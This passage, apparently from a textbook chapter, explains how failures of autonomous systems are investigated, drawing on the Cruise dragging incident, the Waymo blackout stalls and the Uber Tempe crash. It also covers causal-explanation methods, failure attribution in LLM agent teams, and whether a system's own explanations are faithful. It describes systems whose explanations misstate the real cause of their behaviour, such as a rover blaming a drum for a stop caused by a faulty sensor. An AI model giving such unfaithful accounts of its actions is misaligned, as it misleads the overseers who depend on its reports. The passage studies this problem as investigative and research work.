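| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
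| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car's front bumper touched the pedestrian first, but the collision-detection software classified the collision as a side impact. She was so close that the car's body blocked much of the view of its lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. Cruise's protocol based the response to a collision on what the car had hit and where the impact was. According to Cruise, this misclassification led the car to pull over into the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a mapping error kept the software from recognising this.

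The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

The car stopped because the body of the woman it was dragging held back one of its wheels. The software misdiagnosed the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor and slowed the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. An earlier misdiagnosis had started the dragging. Anyone who saw only that the second fail-safe had worked could easily conclude that the software had detected a person under the car.

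The technical report describes an "immediate stop", but Koopman notes that the car's degraded state called for gradual slowing, which fits the three seconds the car took to come to rest.

Exponent found no failed hardware or software, and it declined to name a single root cause because the car, the woman, the Nissan and the surroundings had interacted in such complex ways. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning the design was inadequate for the situation even though nothing had broken.

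### What the records showed

Evidence of the dragging was available almost immediately, but it was divided among several people. Within five seconds of the impact, remote assistance contractors in Arizona had connected to the car's video and audio. One later recalled hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. In San Francisco, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved.

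The car also automatically sent a 3-second clip of the collision to the Arizona centre within seconds, and a 14-second clip followed three minutes later. Both clips showed the collision that triggered the fail-safe, but neither showed the dragging that the fail-safe then caused, which, in Koopman's view, made her injuries much worse.

A 45-second recording from nine cameras did show that the car had moved again after the collision. Cruise's system prioritized this file because there had been a collision, and the file was ready by 2:14 am. But the system notified nobody until 6:28 am, when it had processed all of the car's other data. By then, an engineer had worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved again, and had told colleagues at 3:45 am.

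### What the regulators were told

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that morning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had sent questions in advance. It asked how the car had moved after the impact, and whether the software or a remote assistant could tell that a pedestrian was trapped underneath.

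Cruise's staff decided to play the 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon and did discuss the dragging. Meanwhile, Cruise kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, although its senior communications staff knew by then that this was false.

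Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the collision, but included it in the 30-day report. By then, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and that this had impeded its oversight.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. That finding deserves some caution because the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators, and a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Responding to the report's release, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise,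 and that its report did not discuss GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

Whatever Cruise intended, it treated transparency as if it were explanation. Even if the video had played perfectly, it would have shown the car stopping, moving and stopping again, but not the side-impact classification that connected the first stop to the movement. Officials would have had to notice the movement and ask the right question about it.

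Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation after Cruise had ceased operations, quotes the company's statement that a car with the new version would have stayed where it was.

### When stopping is the hazard

Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over so quickly. A power cut two years later showed that those complaints were about a real danger.

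On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, another driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had adopted these checks early on as a precaution. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

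The SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

Like the rover, the stationary cars looked the same whatever had stopped them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith initially listed three possible causes: the cars had lost their wireless connection, their software had rejected the assistants' suggestions, or the company was managing its queue of requests badly. Waymo later described a backlog, which supports something close to the third. Smith also noticed that some cars were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered. A safety analysis of a single car would have missed this, because the hazard arose from the fleet, its assistants and the streets together.

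Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably shouldn't count as level 4, which requires a vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

After the Cruise collision, Koopman advised waiting briefly for remote assistance before moving, but waiting for remote assistance caused the trouble in the blackout. The two lessons are usually compatible, because collisions seldom involve hundreds of cars at once and assistants can answer quickly. In a power cut, a whole fleet requests help at the same time. An earthquake could cause both collisions and a surge of requests. Koopman told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake.

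### What regulators asked Waymo

The California Public Utilities Commission asked how many vehicles had stopped, for how long, why, and how this affected emergency crews. Waymo at first claimed that its data on stoppages was confidential. Waymo (2026) then disclosed 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve it.

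Waymo objected that the total was a poor measure of its effect on traffic, because it included stops for congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. It added that without expert review of each stop, nobody could be certain in every case that the car had needed help. The objection is reasonable, but Waymo could have given the commission a breakdown if each stop had come with a reliable record of its cause.

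At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators the company had per car. According to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), they said the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals don't need to ask for help. They also described an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise.

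In July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about a pattern of cars blocking ambulances and firefighters or driving into emergency scenes. It called this a "functional insufficiency", said emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases", and summoned the developers to meetings that month to present their solutions. Cruise's chief executive had reportedly called the 2023 collision an "edge case".

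### What a fail-safe should report

These cases suggest six things a fail-safe should report whenever it acts. The last column applies them to the late detection on the rover.

| What to report | The Cruise collision | The rover's late detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A collision, classified as a side impact | The rover reached the distance limit |
| Evidence | The sensor data behind "side", and the recent loss of a tracked pedestrian | The monitor's reading, next to the planner's estimate |
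| Rejected alternatives | An emergency stop, and why the software did not choose it | None, because the monitor can only brake |
| Commands | Pull over, then slow down; the speed of each wheel | Apply the brakes; the speed of each wheel |
| Resulting state | At rest about 20 feet past the first stop, with the space underneath unchecked | At rest at the distance limit, with the planner still running |
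| Human intervention | Remote staff connected during the manoeuvre | Who released the brakes, and when |

An explanation has to show the fail-safe's trigger and the evidence together. "Side impact" sounds like a fact on its own, but a picture of the front bumper hitting someone shows that it is a mistake. On the rover, the planner's estimate would exceed the monitor's reading by 0.5 m, which would point an investigator towards the one-second delay. A faulty monitor sensor could produce the same gap, so the investigator would still have to check the camera picture and the message times.

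Reporting the rejected alternatives is most useful when a fail-safe can choose between several responses. A report that the Cruise car had rejected an emergency stop would have led engineers directly to the rule that depended on which side of the car was hit.

The report of a failure should continue until the machine has finally come to rest. In a 2026 investigation of how Waymo's cars behave in school zones, for example, NHTSA asks for video of collisions from 30 seconds before contact until the end of the event, including any later movement to a stable stop. It also asks whether the car was in a degraded state and why, when the car requested remote help, how long any delay lasted, and what explains the car's decisions. Waymo repeats these questions in its redacted reply.

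A failure report should include human intervention because people can cause, prolong or end a failure. During the blackout, the delay in answering requests was part of the failure. After the Cruise collision, the contractors in Arizona and the company's incident team had different information, and Koopman recommends that remote staff log the information they pass on.

To stay simple, the rover's monitor should send only the rule it applied, its reading, the time and its command to the brakes. A separate program can add the planner's estimate, the wheel speeds and the operator's actions from the event log, but only after the monitor has sent the brake command. That program should also alert someone as soon as the report is ready, since Cruise's most important video was available for more than four hours without an alert.

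## How do investigators get from records to causes?

Once investigators have the records of a failure, they usually work towards its causes in a rough order. For an unplanned stop by the rover, the steps might be:

1. Preserve the evidence by copying the event log, the video and the installed software before anyone restarts or updates the rover.
2. Align the clocks of the detector, the planner, the monitor and any outside sources, such as door records.
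3. Rebuild the timeline of what each component received and did.
4. Replay the recorded data through the same software, or simulate the scene, to check that the stop recurs.
5. Test alternative histories by changing one thing, such as when a message arrived, and running the scene again.
6. Separate the immediate cause from the organisational ones. If the monitor's sensor had been drifting for weeks, why had nobody calibrated it?
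7. Recommend changes, and check that they would have prevented the stop.

In practice the steps overlap, because a simulation that fails to reproduce the stop sends the investigator back to the records.

### The records from Tempe

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 pm, a Volvo test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself with software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, investigated for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers every step above in unusual detail.

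Uber supplied the main dataset, which recorded what the sensors detected, how the software classified each object, where it expected the object to go, and what the car planned and did. A separate set of cameras filmed the road and the operator. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data from around the impact. Investigators found that the Volvo and Uber data agreed on the car's movements, which is a valuable check when the company under investigation has supplied most of the evidence. They timed events in seconds before impact, which gave the records a common reference point.

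Investigators also corrected two misleading accounts of the crash. The operator said that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status. But the tablet's log showed no input from her, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. In the forward-facing video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes it seem that nobody could have seen her sooner. But investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much brighter than it looked on video. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards a colleague with a bicycle could see her from 637 feet away.

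### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from its left. The software's record of her was as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
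| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

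The sensors had detected her for 4.4 seconds before the software recognised the danger. The software misclassified her throughout, and these errors were so harmful because the next component, the path predictor, treated an object as new and discarded its earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Without those positions, the software could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road.

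The predictor then defaulted to a typical goal for each class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The software therefore kept alternating between two predictions, neither of which put her in front of the car.

The car planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The software then began what Uber called "action suppression", a one-second pause before any emergency braking. Uber had added the pause so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. It gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

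When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision within set limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

### Testing alternative histories

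Removing the one-second pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision, because Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s³. A rough calculation suggests that increasing the braking at this rate for the last 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by about 8 mph, so it would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph.

Other changes would have mattered more. The Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, in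 the United Kingdom, tested a real car of the same model with a moving dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

Uber simulated the crash with software from six months after it. In the simulation, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. By then, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and brake without pausing first. The simulation suggests that these changes together would have prevented the crash, but it does not show which of them were necessary.

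Investigators also used the road layout, the lighting, and braking tests to estimate that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

### The operator and the company

The operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and the last glance began 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it.

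The NTSB also asked why Uber had relied on one operator's attention. Without that question, the investigation would have ended by recommending a more careful operator. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times, and research has consistently found that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn before the crash, when it gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars.

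Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the video. When it did, mostly after reports of possible infractions, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. The division also had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing factors that it attributed to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

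Ranking these causes is a matter of judgement. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and so would the Volvo's own automatic braking if it had not been disabled. Simulations cannot show which of these was the real cause and which only contributed. The statement of probable cause omits both the disabled braking and the discarded positions, so someone who read only that statement would miss the engineering faults.

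The agency made six recommendations, but only one was to Uber, to finish setting up its safety management system. The others were to Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and the association of state vehicle administrators, and mostly concerned reviewing companies' safety plans before testing. Uber had already changed its software, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, returned to two operators and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away.

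### What the classifier could not have explained

A perfect explanation of the classifier might have shown which features of a person pushing a bicycle looked like a vehicle, and engineers could have used that to improve the training data. A correct and stable classification might have prevented the crash, because the software could predict a pedestrian's crossing from her observed speed as long as her classification stayed the same.

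But most of the main findings concerned something else:

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The predictor discarded the woman's earlier positions | The sequence of predictions, and the predictor's design |
| The software delayed braking without warning the operator | The log of planned actions, and the braking rules |
| The Volvo's own emergency brakes were off | The design of the test car |
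| The operator was looking at her phone | The inward-facing camera and streaming records |
| Nobody had checked the operator's videos | Company records and interviews |
| Arizona had not reviewed a safety plan for the tests | The state's executive orders |

The first finding is the most closely related to the classifier, but it concerns the connection between two components. Even if the classifier had output an excellent explanation for each change of classification, those explanations would not have shown an investigator that every change erased the record of the woman's movement.

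### What makes an event a cause?

The alternative histories in Tempe rely on the idea that an event is a cause of a failure if changing it, under stated conditions, would have prevented the failure. In the third history of the rover's stop, the detection reached the planner a second late, and this delay was a cause of the stop. If the detection had arrived on time, with the same route, speed and planning rules, the planner would have had the information on how much room was available, and the rover would have turned before reaching the distance limit.

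The stated conditions matter when there is a backup cause. Suppose the first two histories happen on the same patrol. The planner wrongly classifies the route as blocked and stops the rover, but the monitor's faulty sensor would have triggered the brakes two seconds later anyway. If an engineer repairs the planner and reruns the patrol, the rover still stops. Under a simple "but for" test, the planner's command is a cause only if the rover would not have stopped without it, so the test would rule out the planner as a cause.

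That answer is wrong, because the planner's command did stop the rover. The theory of actual causation handles such cases by letting the investigator hold other facts fixed. The monitor had not yet braked when the rover stopped, so the investigator keeps it from braking and removes only the planner's command. The rover then keeps moving, so the command counts as a cause. The faulty sensor did not cause this stop, but it still needs replacing.

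Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, turned this theory into a program that removes obstacles and reruns a simulated crash, the method that Yaacov and colleagues later extended. Let O(S) = 1 if the car crashes in the same way when only the obstacles in the set S are present. S is then a sufficient explanation if

O(S) = 1, and O(S′) = 0 for every smaller set S′ within S

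In other words, these obstacles alone reproduce the crash, and none of them is superfluous.

Any investigator could use two precautions from this procedure. The first is to leave out obstacles that the car had not sensed before it crashed, since they could not have influenced it. The second is to define "the same failure", which here means hitting the same obstacle. For the rover, "it stopped" and "the monitor stopped it" are different failures and could have different explanations.

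Trying every combination of obstacles soon becomes expensive, so the program can first test random removals to estimate how much each obstacle matters. It then searches in that order and trims the result. Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles, with these median results when the program used 200 random tests:

| Obstacles | Obstacles in the smallest explanation | Simulations, trying every combination | Simulations, guided search |
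|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found an explanation of the smallest size in every case, but it saved work only in the more crowded scenes. Without the trimming step, it needed only about 207 simulations for 15 obstacles, but the median explanation grew from 3 obstacles to 7.5.

### Why reproducing a crash may not show how to avoid it

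An engineer can use a sufficient explanation to reproduce a crash for testing, but it may not show how to prevent the crash. In the scene from Yaacov and colleagues described earlier, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the crash, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. If an engineer removes only obstacle 3, the car still crashes because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain.

Yaacov and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation. If V is the set of all the obstacles, a set N is a necessary explanation if

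O(V without N) = 0, and O(V without N′) = 1 for every smaller set N′ within N

This search starts from the full scene and looks for a set of removals, all of them needed, that prevents the crash. Here, removing both obstacles 1 and 3 prevents it. On the patrol where the rover had two faults, either the planner's error or the monitor's faulty sensor is enough to cause an unplanned stop. Either fault is therefore a sufficient explanation for someone who wants to reproduce such a stop, but preventing one requires repairing both.

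The experiments used 100 generated crashes on each of 15 track layouts in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles. The program could not remove the obstacle that the car had hit, since that answer would be trivial. The guided search needed fewer simulations than trying every combination in every setting, but the reduction varied widely. The average number of simulations fell from 447 to 97 in one LiteRacer setting, but only from 340 to 324 in one MetaDrive setting.

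They also used the explanations to find a similar scene in which the car did not fail. With 400 simulations for each crash, their method and random changes to the scene both always found a safe scene in LiteRacer, but the one their method found was usually closer to the original. In MetaDrive, no method succeeded every time, but theirs had the highest success rate.

A necessary explanation guarantees only that the car no longer crashes in the same way, so it might hit something else instead. Anyone who uses the method to choose a repair should also check the new outcome.

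The methods in both papers change only the car's surroundings, so neither identifies a faulty component. They also assume that each obstacle can change independently, whereas the rover's components depend on one another. For example, a late detection changes the planner's decision, which changes where the monitor brakes. Engineers could apply the same reasoning to the rover's messages, but they would need a simulator that reproduces these dependencies and their timing.

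### Mock accidents

Researchers who stage a mock accident know its cause, so they can check whether investigators find it, which nobody can do with certainty after a real accident. Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident involving an exoskeleton, and the investigators correctly identified the power failure. This is encouraging, but one small accident is little evidence of how well people would investigate a machine with many interacting parts.

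Winkle and colleagues proposed a more realistic exercise in 2020, with an actor playing the elderly woman in their care-robot scenario. A neighbour and a paramedic, neither of them a roboticist, would come upon the scene without warning of the accident and then write down what they had seen. A team with expertise in accident investigation, care robots and supported housing would have one day to study their statements and the robot's data and report what it believed had happened and why. The researchers would film the team at work.

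This was a plan, with no results to report. Including witnesses is a good idea because people will also give accounts of a real accident. The Tempe operator's account of using the tablet shows why investigators need to compare statements with records.

### Finding the faulty step among software agents

Teams of language-model agents produce a readable log of messages and actions, so another language model can try to investigate a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause with the same kind of counterfactual. An agent's mistake at a given step is a decisive error if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success, and the earliest decisive error counts as the cause.

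The Who&When test set contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts together spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first-round labels. The highest accuracy of any automated method was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Accuracy had improved considerably by October 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of popular films at step 12, another agent overlooked an entry in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The system correctly identified step 16 as the cause, since the agent there had the information it needed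 but misused it.

| Test set and method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results from Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, a 2026 model reading the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues' system with the same model | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, the 2026 model reading the whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues' system with the same model | 85.4% | 80.3% |

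The 2025 figures are averages over slightly different test conditions, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the next two. Still, using a newer model alone barely improved the score for finding the exact step, while tracing the dependencies nearly tripled it. The advantage is much smaller for someone who only needs to know where to start reading. The simple method came within three steps of the error in 68.5% of the Who&When runs, compared with 71.7% for the new system.

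The Who&When Pro scores overstate how accurately the system finds errors. Researchers built this larger set of 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The labels are more reliable because the researchers know what they changed, but the inserted error can leave traces that reveal its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs from one agent system, ALFAgent, choosing the last step that contained any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. Deng and colleagues' step scores include runs from that system. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests because attribution on them was "nearly saturated". The 52.7% score on naturally occurring failures is probably a better guide to what an investigator could expect. At that rate, the system names the wrong step almost half the time.

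Such diagnoses can still be useful to developers. When Deng and colleagues fed theirs into a program that rewrites an agent's instructions, the agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual method.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error assumes that once a step is corrected, the agents act correctly from then on. This makes early mistakes more likely to be blamed, and an agent whose job was to catch them can escape blame. In the Tempe crash, a search for the earliest decisive error might stop at the first wrong classification and never reach the discarded positions, the disabled brakes or the distracted operator. An accident report needs more than a single name and step number, though these may be a good place to start debugging.

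### What a court needs to know

Finding out how a death happened is also different from deciding who must pay for it. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages arising from the accident. A court hearing such a claim therefore has to establish the facts again.

Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, to lawyers, set out what those questions are in claims for compensation. Their paper is a research proposal based on legal and technical literature, and they did not test explanations in court. They cite earlier work in which engineers wanted to know what a system believed and what it was trying to do. A court needs some of this too, but only so far as it helps to decide three legal issues:

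| Issue | What an engineer would ask | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Why did the operator miss the hazard, and what would keep the next one attentive? | What was the operator's duty, when could they rely on the system, and could they have overridden it? |
| Defect | Which component or connection should change? | Did the product fall below the legal standard, for example because of a failed sensor, poor design or inadequate training for its surroundings? |
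| Causation | Which changes would prevent similar failures? | Did this defect or breach of duty materially contribute to this harm? |

The person making the claim usually has to prove these things, and the evidence often lies outside the record of the accident. Buiten and colleagues point out that a court may need failure rates for the whole fleet to judge how often a system malfunctions and in what situations. It may also need "second-order" explanations, which are evidence of what the system or its maker told users before and during operation. In Tempe, the system gave no alert when action suppression began, which would bear on whether the operator had a fair chance to intervene. Her training would count against her, because it required her to keep her hands close to the wheel and her foot close to the brake.

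An engineer can act on a likely cause before anyone has settled who was to blame. If the rover's monitor gives false readings, replacing its sensor is cheap and sensible even if the late messages turn out to have contributed more to the harm. A court, however, has to decide what caused one particular harm, and the fact that a repair would reduce future risk does not prove that the old part caused it.

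A court, however, can sometimes decide with less technical detail. Buiten and colleagues argue that the court may not need to know exactly what happened inside the system if it can establish that the producer marketed the system irresponsibly or tested it inadequately for its surroundings. They would not accept a producer's defence that nobody can know what an AI system will do, and would require the producer to explain how it had dealt with that unpredictability. They also suggest that a claimant's case could be stronger if the producer had rejected a reasonable design that was easier to explain. But an explanation written by an opaque language model might itself be inaccurate, so the court would have to check that too.

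## Can a system's own explanations be believed?

A court or investigator that receives a system's explanation of its own behaviour has to decide how much weight to give it. An explanation is understandable if its audience can follow it, persuasive if they accept it, and faithful if it accurately describes what produced the behaviour. The best explanations have all three properties, but each can occur without the others.

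Take the history of the rover's stop in which the planner wanted to carry on and the safety monitor braked because its faulty sensor gave a reading below 1 m. The rover might send its operator any of these messages:

| Message | Understandable? | Persuasive? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I stopped because a person was in the aisle", next to a picture of an empty aisle | Yes | No | No |
| "Fused obstacle posterior exceeded the envelope", with a colourful heat map | No | Yes, to an operator who trusts technical language | No |
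| "SM2 0.84 < 1.00 BRK 1" | No | No, it looks like a glitch | Yes |
| "I stopped because there was a drum ahead" | Yes | Yes | No |

The message about the drum would do the most harm. The camera picture shows a drum and the detector reported one, so the operator has no reason to doubt the message. The operator would probably steer the rover around the drum and leave the faulty sensor in place. That sensor now reads too low, but it may later read too high when the rover really is too close.

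### Deducing explanations from models

Leue and colleagues would rule out such messages with their correctness requirement, R5, under which an explanation must be "deducible from provably correct system models and context models". They consider this achievable because engineers build systems from models, and the same models can yield correct explanations of the system's behaviour.

This works well for explicit plans and rules. Suppose the planner has a rule to stop if an obstacle blocks the route. If the log shows that the planner believed an obstacle was blocking the route, both the stop and its explanation follow from the rule. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that the checking tool for Gwendolen agents examines the code the agent will run. This avoids a common weakness of such proofs, that the model may differ from the finished program. The log is still needed to show which beliefs the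 planner held, because the rules establish only what follows from those beliefs.

The requirement can't be met for the rover's detector. The network's weights are an exact model of the detector, and anyone could deduce its output from them by working through millions of multiplications, but nobody would understand the resulting explanation. A summary that people can understand, such as "it responds to upright cylinders", isn't provably correct, because the network may depart from it on the next picture. Proving that the detector recognises drums correctly would also require a mathematical definition of how a drum looks in pixels, and engineers use learning because they can't write one.

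Models of the environment have a different weakness, because they can be out of date. Suppose a worker moved a drum yesterday and nobody updated the map. The rover explains that it can't go to Waypoint X because a drum stands less than 1 m away. The explanation follows from the map and correctly gives the planner's reason for rejecting the waypoint, but the drum is gone. Because correctness depends so much on the type of model, Leue and colleagues advise engineers to choose the type carefully.

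R5 therefore seems reasonable for some components and too strict for others. The rover's contract could apply it to the planner's rules and the monitor's distance check. For the detector, the contract could instead require an accurate report of the detector's output and its measured error rate. Leue and colleagues don't count an incorrect account as an explanation, so a rover that relies on a camera could explain very little under their definition.

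### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Many explanation tools build a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin argued that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which. Even when their outputs agree, the two models may have used different information.

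She was also sceptical of heat maps. In one of her examples, a network's heat map of a dog photograph looks much the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so knowing which parts of the image the network used reveals little about how it used them.

Rudin's remedy is to use a model that people can read directly, and she disputes that such models are usually less accurate. In her best-known example, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She proposed that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well.

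The usual reply is that criminal records are an easy case because they consist of a few meaningful quantities, such as a person's age, whereas a camera image consists of millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Rudin herself limited her strongest claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features. For images, she pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Such a network might identify a bird because its wing resembles a wing in a training picture. These networks can be nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but they measure resemblance using their own internal representations, which may not match what a person sees.

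The other reply is that an interpretable model may perform worse. If developers are right that end-to-end training makes a car drive better, an interpretable car might be easier to investigate but crash more often. Rudin's proposal applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so it doesn't resolve this tradeoff.

Her argument is strong for the rover's planner, which can be a short list of rules, but weak for its detector. The architecture from Luckcuck and colleagues makes a similar division, limiting learning to tasks such as recognising objects.

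### Do driving models do what they write?

The reason a driving model writes before it acts may have little to do with the action, even though the model seems to avoid Rudin's objection, because no second model is imitating it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Alpamayo-R1 left the drivable area less often when it wrote reasons, which is evidence that its reasoning is functional but doesn't show whether it is faithful.

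In some designs, the system's written explanation cannot be the cause of the path it chooses. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes models that produce both the explanation and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the explanation.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning of four models whose paths are supposed to depend on it, kept the camera images the same, and measured how far the planned path moved. One edit deleted the reasoning text, and another reversed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because any change of wording can affect a model's output, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They then compared each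 result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

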